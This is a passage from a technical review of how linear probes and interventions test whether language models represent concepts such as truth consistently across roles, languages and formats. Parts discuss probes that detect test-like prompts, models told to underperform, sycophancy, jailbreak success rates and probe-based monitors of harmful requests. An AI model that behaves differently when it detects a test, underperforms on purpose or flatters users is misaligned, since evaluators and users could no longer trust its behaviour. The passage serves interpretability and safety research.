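This remedy is close to the opposite-day training, yet Lampinen and colleagues' improved probe still reversed. A difference between models can't easily explain this, because von Klinski and colleagues' probe also kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But the characters in von Klinski and colleagues' study came from a single instruction, while the chakras conversation built up over many turns. They also read the activation at the end of a full-sentence reply instead of at the word "Yes" or "No". Applying their probe to the chakras conversation would help decide between the role explanation and a faulty probe, but they leave long conversations to future work.

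Some evidence suggests that giving a model a role changes the concepts themselves as well as the readout. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond as an American liberal or an American conservative. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without such an instruction, where common words fell between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to where they fell between "good" and "bad" (r = 0.02). When the model was told to respond as a liberal, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75), and when it was told to respond as a conservative, the relation was reversed and about as strong. A fault in a truth probe can't explain this change in how the concepts were arranged.

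Kozlowski and colleagues' truth and morality probes, trained on activations from the model without a role, mostly stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements when the model was given one, just as the generic questions stayed stable in Gemma. On disputed statements, the probes' outputs shifted toward the role's views. For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, one probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a role, 98% with the liberal role and below 50% with the conservative role. But many of the disputed statements have no agreed answer, and the probes read activations from just before the reply, which may largely reflect what the model is about to say.

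A lasting change of belief is the least likely explanation for the effects of prompts and conversations on probe readouts. When a single instruction sets up a character, faulty probes cause many of the failures. In long conversations and political roles, the readout probably reflects the role's view, though nobody has shown that a better probe would fail to recover the model's default view in these cases.

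### Test-like prompts

The wording of a test is also a kind of context. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for random directions and 0.58 for prompt length. In four sets of deception tests, it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

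The probe may partly detect formatting, since it also tended to classify benchmark-style maths questions from real users as test-like. Adding the probe's direction to the activations hardly changed how the model performed when told to underperform on a test, so there is little evidence that the model acts on the distinction between tests and ordinary use. But if its activations differ between the two, a truth readout that is consistent across a test set may not be consistent in ordinary use. A tester can check this by including the change of setting among the transformations, presenting the Paris statement once as a numbered exam item and once in the middle of a user's holiday plans.

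## Telling a faulty probe from an inconsistent model

When a probe's readout changes between two versions of an input, the model may represent the concept differently in each. Or the probe may have been detecting something that only correlated with the concept in its training data, as several older truth probes did when models played characters.

A faulty probe can also make an inconsistent model look consistent, and this error is harder to notice. Suppose a truth probe detects only whether a city and a country often appear together. "Paris" and "France" are spelled the same in English and French, so the probe will probably label "Paris is in France" true in both languages, whether or not the model represents truth in French.

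| What the probe reads | Model represents the concept the same way | Model represents it differently |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | Readout stays the same | Readout changes |
| A cue that survives the transformation | Readout stays the same | Readout stays the same (a missed fault) |
| A cue that the transformation alters | Readout changes (a false alarm) | Readout changes |

The readout alone therefore can't show whether the model is consistent. A tester also needs evidence about what the probe reads.

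### Horse probes that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes on the wrong cues. They used ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
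3. Train another probe to distinguish those 50 images from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of which contain a horse.

The deliberately faulty probes averaged 74% accuracy, and the ordinary ones 81%. A probe can evidently come close to normal accuracy by using spurious cues, which are features that tend to accompany a concept but aren't part of it, such as the pasture around a horse.

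The two probes for each object had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes also rely heavily on spurious cues. The cosine is weak evidence for this, because the faulty probe was trained on images chosen using the ordinary one. Training on images that score highly along a direction will tend to produce a similar direction, whatever the cue. Some of the false positives for "horse" may also have shown animals such as cows, and the probe could then have learned legs and fur, which are real features of horses.

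### Three kinds of alignment metric

The researchers propose three kinds of metric for whether a probe reads the intended concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after the tester replaces each image's background with a random one that doesn't contain the concept.
- **The segmentation score** shows where in the image the probe finds its evidence. A linear probe's score is a sum, so a tester can divide it among regions of the image. The metric is the share of the positive contributions that fall on the object itself.
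- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little a harmless change, such as flipping the image, moves the activation along the probe's direction.

If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the activation, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

A value of 1 means that all the movement was at right angles to v, so the readout didn't change.

They also tested translation-invariant probes, which give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. An ordinary probe can weight each position differently. For example, many of the probes for "building" responded to the top corners of the image, possibly because sky there shows that the photograph was taken outdoors. Translation-invariant probes did this much less. The table also includes probes trained to match the object's outline.

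| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, translation-invariant | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Trained on outlines, translation-invariant | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

Translation invariance improved almost every figure slightly. With new backgrounds, the ordinary probe did little better than guessing, and the best probe reached only 61%. These low scores may come partly from the network itself, which may represent a horse less clearly when the horse is pasted into, for example, a photo of a kitchen.

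The robustness figures are less impressive than they look. When activations have 10,000 dimensions, a random direction scores about 0.99, because almost any movement in activation space is nearly at right angles to it. A tester should therefore compare a probe's robustness with that of random directions and check that the probe is accurate.

A translation-invariant probe is also unsuitable for testing whether a network represents a horse the same way on the left and right of an image, because it ignores position by design. Similarly, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest training language probes on altered inputs so that they ignore misspellings or the choice of language, but warn that a robustness test on the same alterations then loses its diagnostic value.

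### Equally accurate probes can read different things

The training data largely determine which cues a probe picks up. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) starts with a simple example of two probes that score restaurant reviews. The first probe's score is T, which is 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't. The second's is T + 0.5N, where N is defined the same way for the food.

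| Service | Food | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes the score T + 0.5N by 0.5. A tester who compared the two versions of the review might blame the model for an unstable representation of service.

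Klein looked for this effect in two models, with seven and nine billion parameters. He trained many linear probes on data in which a concept and an irrelevant cue agreed 90% of the time, then edited test texts to change only the cue. The table shows how much this edit shifted the readout for the Qwen model, as a percentage of the gap between the two classes' average scores. Each range covers probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

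| Concept | Cue that the edit changed | Shift in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Praise or criticism of the food | 54–83% |
| Surgeon or nurse | The person's gender | 9–42% |
| Negative or positive review | Whether the writer uses "I", "my" and so on | 11–22% |
| Negative or positive review | Whether the text contains words like "not" | 3–12% |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved the scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap, so editing alone doesn't explain the larger shifts. The food figures come from few examples, though. Two language models checked whether each edit had changed only the cue, and they accepted just 86 of the 210 food edits.

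When Klein balanced the training data so that cue and concept were unrelated, the net shift fell to at most 8% of the gap in every setting except service, where it was still 28%. The correlation in the training set matters more than the one in ordinary text. First-person wording appears in about two-thirds of both negative and positive reviews, yet the probes learned it as a cue once the training set linked it to negative ones.

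More data won't necessarily solve the problem. In the image study, difference-of-means probes hardly improved as the training set grew. If 99 of 100 horse images show a pasture, one image of a horse on a beach barely changes the average, but logistic regression can adjust its weights to fit the exception.

The cue may also be a property of the whole dataset. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that graded the proficiency of language learners from their writing. The probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on texts from the collections they were trained on, but by only 0.043 on texts from other collections, on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The researchers think the probes had partly learned the language and topic of the texts.

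### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training a second probe on meaningless labels.

Suppose a truth dataset contains 40 city–country pairs, each in ten wordings. The tester tosses a coin for each pair and gives all ten wordings the resulting label. "Paris is in France" might become false in every wording, and "Paris is in Japan" true. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each pair and memorising its label. The tester trains on eight wordings of each pair and tests on the other two, with both the real and the random labels:

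| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Nonlinear | 96% | 91% | 5 points |

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have got nearly all of its score by memorising pairs. If it did, it would pass a paraphrase test without detecting whether statements are true.

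Hewitt and Liang ran this test on ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

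Making the nonlinear probe much smaller raised its selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training to stop networks memorising, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points). The first layer's small accuracy advantage may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

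Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it can describe the labels, which accounts for the effort of learning them as well as the final accuracy.

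A control task of this kind is useful only if the test items repeat something from the training set. If the tester holds out whole cities, as recommended earlier, no probe can do better than chance on random labels for new pairs. The tester then learns nothing more from selectivity than from ordinary accuracy.

Control tasks with fully random labels also don't detect spurious cues. Mishra and colleagues conclude that their medical probe reads correctness and not spurious structure because it fell to chance on shuffled labels. But shuffling the labels also breaks their link with answer length, so a probe that read only length would have fallen to chance too.

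To test whether a probe relies on a particular cue, one can shuffle the labels only among items that share that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for token position. Its probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed, and patching succeeded more often at early positions. With the labels shuffled within each position, a probe could still use position but nothing else. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. For the medical answers, one could likewise shuffle labels among answers of the same length.

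### What linear probes miss

The low selectivity of nonlinear probes is a reason to prefer linear ones, but linear probes can miss information that the model has. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed this with a network that compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstructed it. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction showed this more and more reliably. The information must therefore have passed through the 32 numbers, and a small nonlinear probe tracked it much better.

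Transforming the input might have a similar effect. If a linear probe fails on statements translated into French, even after retraining, the model may still distinguish true from false, but in a form that no single direction captures.

The same researchers tested whether a probe's accuracy indicates how important a concept is. For each of six concepts, they retrained the neural network of Stockfish, a leading chess program, without any positions that contained the concept, and had it play 9,000 games against the normal version. Two of the concepts were that only one player has a pair of bishops and that only one has a pair of knights. Probes detected these almost equally well, but removing the bishop positions lowered Stockfish's rating by 21.7 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, compared with only 10.0 for the knight positions.

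Across the six concepts, importance correlated at 0.69 with a linear probe's accuracy and at 0.73 with a nonlinear probe's. The correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.92 when Pálsson and Björnsson instead used the drop in accuracy between the normal network and the retrained one. Six concepts are too few to rank the methods, but the bishops and knights show that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal importance.

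Comparing the trained network with an untrained one didn't help in the chess study. High probe accuracy can mislead, partly because probes can often read a concept from a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden quantities through a fixed nonlinear scrambling and into a network with random weights. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly.

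The random network and a trained one differed when the researchers reversed the prediction, using the two quantities to predict the activations. The quantities explained 99% of the variation in the trained network (with a penalty on large weights) and about 20% in the random one. Probes also transferred less well to new values in the random network unless it was very wide. Transfer is therefore a stricter test than accuracy, though a failed transfer still needs an explanation.

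### A diagnostic sequence

Suppose an English truth probe labels 95% of new English statements correctly, but only 60% of their French translations. These checks help to find out why:

1. Confirm that the probe works on held-out statements in English.
2. Train a new probe on French and test it on held-out French statements.
3. Compare the directions of the English and French probes.
4. Subtract each language's average activation and apply the English probe again.
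5. Test both probes on hard negatives in their own languages.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds and at every layer.
7. Compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the text.

As in the transfer matrix, if a probe trained on French reaches 93%, the English probe's weights or threshold don't fit French. If the French probe stays near 50%, the failed transfer remains unexplained.

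The cosine between two probe directions is hard to interpret without knowing how much a direction varies across inputs of the same kind. A tester can measure this by training two probes on different halves of the English data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) made this comparison for directions that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Directions from different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different prompt wrappers (the text placed around each item) had a cosine of only 0.37. So the choice of items can't explain the difference between wrappers.

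Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had far more numbers per activation than training images, so for every object at least one direction, and usually many, separated the training images perfectly. Different training algorithms then chose different directions. A low cosine between two such probes may therefore not be evidence about the model.

Even a real rotation may be harmless if it is moderate. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves for a simple case that a transferred probe separates the classes better when the two contexts' directions are closer, and reverses them when the cosine is negative. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models and applied them to later models built from those four. The direction between safe and harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees,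 yet the probes' AUROC never fell by more than 0.015 on either of two sets of prompts, and in some cases it rose. In simulations by Ying and colleagues, the plain cosine sometimes explained as little as 1% of the variation in transfer, so their weighted cosine is the safer measure.

**Shared shift.** If subtracting the averages restores the English probe's accuracy to about 93%, a shared shift caused the failure. The model keeps the same arrangement in both languages, and a monitor needs only a new threshold for French. This test requires both sets to contain the same proportion of true statements, as matched pairs do. Otherwise the averages differ partly because one set has more true statements, and subtracting them removes some of the signal the probe is meant to detect.

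**Hard negatives and text-only classifiers** show whether the English probe was sound in the first place. Tsatsos trained his probes on prompts that use the same alarming words in safe and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On these prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's.

On a set of prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across models. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. They evidently respond to alarming language as well as harm, so they might appear consistent under any paraphrase that keeps the alarming words. When a text-only classifier performs as well as a probe, the test set can't rule out that the probe relies on surface cues, but this doesn't prove that it does.

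Hard negatives can also help testers choose a better probe. When Klein selected probes by their performance on examples where the concept and the cue disagreed, the effect of gender on the surgeon–nurse readout in Qwen fell from 22% to 13% of the gap, while the AUROC fell by only 0.001.

**Seeds and layers.** A difference that appears with only one random seed probably comes from the probe. If it appears at only some layers, as with truth and negation, the tester should limit the conclusion to those layers. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran a thorough version of this check, training real and control probes with three seeds at every layer, for 12 concepts and 19 stages of a model's training.

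The results are most informative in combination:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The English probe fails hard negatives in English | A faulty probe, whether or not its readout changes in French |
| The English probe recovers after the averages are subtracted | A shared shift, with the same arrangement in both languages |
| The French probe works, both probes pass hard negatives and beat the text-only classifier, but neither transfers, for all seeds and at all layers | A model that represents truth differently in the two languages |
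| The English probe works in both languages and passes hard negatives in both | A consistent model |
| The English probe works in both languages, but a text-only classifier does equally well | Undecided, because both may rely on a surface cue |
| The French probe fails | Undecided, because the model, the translations, the training data or the linear probe could be at fault |

### Cases that stay undecided

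When the French probe fails, a nonlinear probe can sometimes help explain why. If the nonlinear probe succeeds on new cities and countries, memorising pairs can't explain the result, so the French activations probably contain truth in a nonlinear form. But the probe could instead have learned to work out the answer from other information in the activations, such as the names of the city and the country. If the nonlinear probe also fails, the tester still can't tell whether the probe is faulty or the model is inconsistent.

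A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the two versions lack a common direction, since the training data may have led the probe to a different one. Joint training can't settle the question, for the reasons given earlier, but changing the activations and observing the output can provide further evidence.

Sometimes the probe and the model both contribute to an inconsistent result. Klein's service probes still responded to changes in the food after he balanced the training data. In the models' activations, the directions for good service and good food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows the service direction will also respond to food. Balanced data can't completely separate two concepts that the model represents in overlapping ways. A tester could train the probe to ignore food, and Klein's attempts to remove the cue's direction did reduce the effect. But the resulting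 probe would show only the part of the model's representation of service that is independent of food.

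## Checking that the model uses what the probe reads

Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain a concept. If the later layers don't use the part of the activation that the probe reads, the concept can be consistent across languages without affecting the model's output. To find out whether the model uses the concept, a tester has to change the activations and observe the output.

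### Removing the concept

If a model uses a concept for a task, removing the concept should make it worse at the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is h − (h·v)v.
3. Train another probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no probe beats always guessing the most common label.
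4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and measure how much worse it does its task.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, as a control.

Researchers tested BERT, an older language model, on predicting words it could already see, so its accuracy started at about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
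|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words just as well after the boundary information was removed. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

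The first row shows how the method can mislead by removing too much. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more precise methods, including mean projection, which deletes only one direction per category. Using it to remove fine-grained parts of speech deleted 45 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy to 65%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 94%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the original figure of 12% greatly exaggerates how much.

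A tester can also remove too little of the concept, most often by deleting only one direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the model stores a concept twice. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for a true statement and (−1, −1) for a false one, and the probe uses the first number. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe fails, but a new one can read truth from the second number. If the later layers also use the second number, the model's answers stay the same, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use truth.

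Jiang found this in models that track a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.02%, while deleting every direction that a linear probe could find eliminated most of its accuracy. The safeguard is to train a new probe after the deletion. If the new probe can still read the concept, the deletion was incomplete, and the size of the performance drop doesn't show whether the model needed the concept.

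A concept removed from one layer can also return in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A tester should therefore check the later layers as well as the altered one.

Erasing one concept can also erase others correlated with it. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a text in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the grammatical number, so removing every trace of number also removes information about the verb. Similarly, if Japan appeared only in false statements, erasing truth would erase information about Japan, and any damage to the model's performance could come from either loss.

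### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Activation patching suits consistency tests well because it can directly compare two versions of an input. For the Paris statement, a tester would:

1. Run the model on "La ville de Paris se trouve en France" and save the activation at the full stop.
2. Run it on "The city of Paris is in Japan" and replace the activation at the full stop with the saved one.
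3. See whether the model's verdict changes from false to true.
4. Repeat the swap with the false French statement, which should leave the verdict at false.

If the true French statement changes the verdict as often as the true English one does, the two activations are interchangeable for this purpose.

The swap transfers much more than truth, however. The French activation may also carry the information that the country is France, and the model could use this to work out the verdict again. To test the probe's direction alone, one can replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

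new activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the saved activation.

This narrower swap can mislead in a different way because, as Jiang explains, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose true statements have the activation (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), while the later layers use only the second number, which is zero for all these statements. A probe along the direction (1, 1) separates true from false perfectly. Patching a false statement along that direction changes its activation from (−2, 0) to (0, 2). Because the second number is no longer zero, the output may well change, even though the model never used the information the probe reads. Replacing the whole activation with (2, 0) would have no effect on the output, so comparing the two swaps can expose the problem.

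### Adding more of the concept

Researchers have used steering with a concept direction to insert "not" into translations. If steering changes the output as intended and random directions of the same size don't, the model can respond to the concept direction. But strong steering may push the activations far outside their usual range, so success doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use.

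A direction can detect a concept perfectly and still steer the model badly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 separated questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1. The model often made up an answer. Adding the difference-of-means direction for "invented", which should have made the model more cautious, made it refuse less often and make up more answers.

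A flaw in the probe may partly explain this result, because the invented names also looked unusual. The length of the vector the model assigns to a name before any processing was enough to identify 83% of the cases. The probe's direction may therefore have captured odd spelling as well as the model's lack of knowledge.

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with a formatting choice, where one direction both detected and controlled whether the model put its output in a code block. None of 100 random directions had the same effect. However, they built the direction from the model's output weights for the two possible first tokens and added it in the last six of 26 layers. That comes close to raising one token's score directly, so the result is weak evidence about concepts such as truth.

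Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied which parts of a truth probe matter in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had been told to lie about simple facts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features.

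They then deleted groups of features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features deleted | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% to 27%, depending on the number deleted |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Deleting the features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared features. A consistency test could therefore detect a change in the probe's score that has almost no effect on the model's answer.

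The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, which made a large effect likely. When they chose and tested features on separate halves of the data, the shared features changed 12% of answers and the probe's own changed 9%. They had also ranked the probe's features without considering how active each one was. When they took activity into account, the selected features changed 18% of answers, so the probe as a whole is more closely connected to the model's behaviour than its largest weights suggest.

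### Invariant concepts and the heads that drive the answer

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that represent a concept independently of format are the same parts that produce the answer.

The prompts covered seven relational concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in three formats, open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each concept in each format, or 1,050 in total. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The models were two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion.

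To find the attention heads that drive the answer, they used patching. They scrambled the examples in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?") so that it no longer conveyed the concept. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

causal effect = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it).

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.25, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.20. The head's final score is its average effect over all the prompts and formats.

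To find the heads that represent concepts independently of format, they calculated the cosine similarity of a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They then compared these similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair:

invariance score = ρ(similarities, same concept or not).

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A head scores highly if its output for an English antonym question resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym question more than its output for an English plural question.

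The two rankings had no heads in common among the top five in any of the models.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0 | 1 | 13 |

These models have hundreds or thousands of heads, so two unrelated rankings would also usually share none of their top five, and the result doesn't mean that the two roles exclude each other. In the smaller Llama model, the two rankings share 28 of their top 100 heads, well above the 10 or so expected by chance. But a tester who picked the most invariant heads would have missed the ones with the largest effect on the answer.

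A function vector is the sum of the top causal heads' outputs, and a concept vector is the sum of the top invariant heads' outputs. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words, so the difference wasn't just due to one format needing a letter and the other a word. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although they kept some trace of the format.

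To compare the two vectors' effects, the researchers mixed examples of two concepts in one prompt, with three English antonym pairs followed by two translations from English into French. When given a new English word, the models tended to translate it. The researchers then added an antonym vector and measured how much the probability of each next token changed. The table gives the largest increase for the word "salty" in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

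| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across the concepts, function vectors typically had a stronger effect than concept vectors when their format matched the test prompt's. When the formats differed, function vectors often pushed the model towards French or the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors generally had weaker but more consistent effects.

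A model can therefore represent a concept independently of format but produce its answers through a mechanism that depends on format. A probe trained on the concept heads could pass every test of format while the answers depended on other heads, so passing doesn't guarantee that the model behaves consistently. A format-dependent mechanism isn't necessarily faulty, though. In their earlier study, Opiełka and colleagues found that the models answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, although function vectors differed sharply between formats there too.

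### Do concept vectors matter after all?

The steering results seem to address this concern, because if adding a concept vector changes the answer, the later layers must be able to use it. In a further experiment that supports this, concept vectors from English questions made the model favour Spanish antonyms when the prompt was in Spanish. The vector apparently supplied the concept "antonym" while the prompt supplied the language, as one would hope if the concept is shared between languages.

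But the researchers had to multiply the vectors by 10 or 15 to get the best results, and concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples. At ordinary strength, replacing the output of a concept head did little to restore the correct answer on a scrambled prompt, whether the replacement came from the same format or a different one. In all six combinations of formats, the five heads with the largest effect included at least one function head and no concept heads. So the steering results show that the model can use the abstract concept, but not that it normally does.

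The patching evidence also has gaps. Replacements taken from open questions raised the probability of the right multiple-choice answer by at most 0.02, so they give little evidence about which heads matter for multiple-choice questions. The method also tests one head at a time, so it could miss heads that each contribute only part of the effect.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads may detect the concept and pass it on to the function heads, which carry out the task. Or they may be a backup that has little effect while the main mechanism works. Under the first explanation, an inconsistent concept vector would be an early sign of inconsistent answers, but under the second it might make no difference. Deleting the concept heads as a group, then checking both the answers and the function vectors, would help decide between them.

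Their earlier study also found correct concept vectors on questions that the model got wrong. This is limited evidence that the model represents a concept without using it, because a model may recognise that a question asks for an antonym without knowing the right one.

### Training a model to be consistent

Another way to test whether internal invariance produces consistent behaviour is to train a model for one and measure the other. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, using pairs of prompts: a clean prompt, which is a plain question or request, and a wrapped prompt, which adds text that shouldn't affect the response. In the sycophancy tests, the added text was the user's preference for a wrong answer. In the others, it was a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request.

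They compared two methods:

- **Matching outputs.** The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the wrapped one.
- **Matching activations.** The model learns to process the wrapped prompt with the activations it originally had for the clean one. The training minimises

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here h₀ is the activation in the original model, which stays fixed.

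Before training, they used patching to estimate what a perfect match could achieve. A two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 resisted the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Replacing its activations for the wrapped prompt with those for the clean one, at every layer and position, raised this to 86%. Patching only one layer gave 65%.

The 86% is unsurprising, since the model calculates its answer from those same activations. The 65% is more relevant to probes. Even with a complete match at one layer, much of the sycophancy remained, because the added text could still affect the answer through other layers. A probe checks only one direction at one layer, so a pass guarantees even less.

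The two training methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Matching outputs worked much better against jailbreaks, as these results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show. The last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Trained to match | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the activation method, which matched only the tokens at the end of the prompts because matching every position made training unstable. A jailbreak that adds text at the end leaves few shared tokens to match.

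Irpan and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency during sycophancy training in a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Training on outputs moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though this method makes answers more consistent. Answers can therefore become more consistent without the activations as a whole becoming more alike. The researchers didn't measure individual concepts, so a readout of truth, for example, might still have become more stable.

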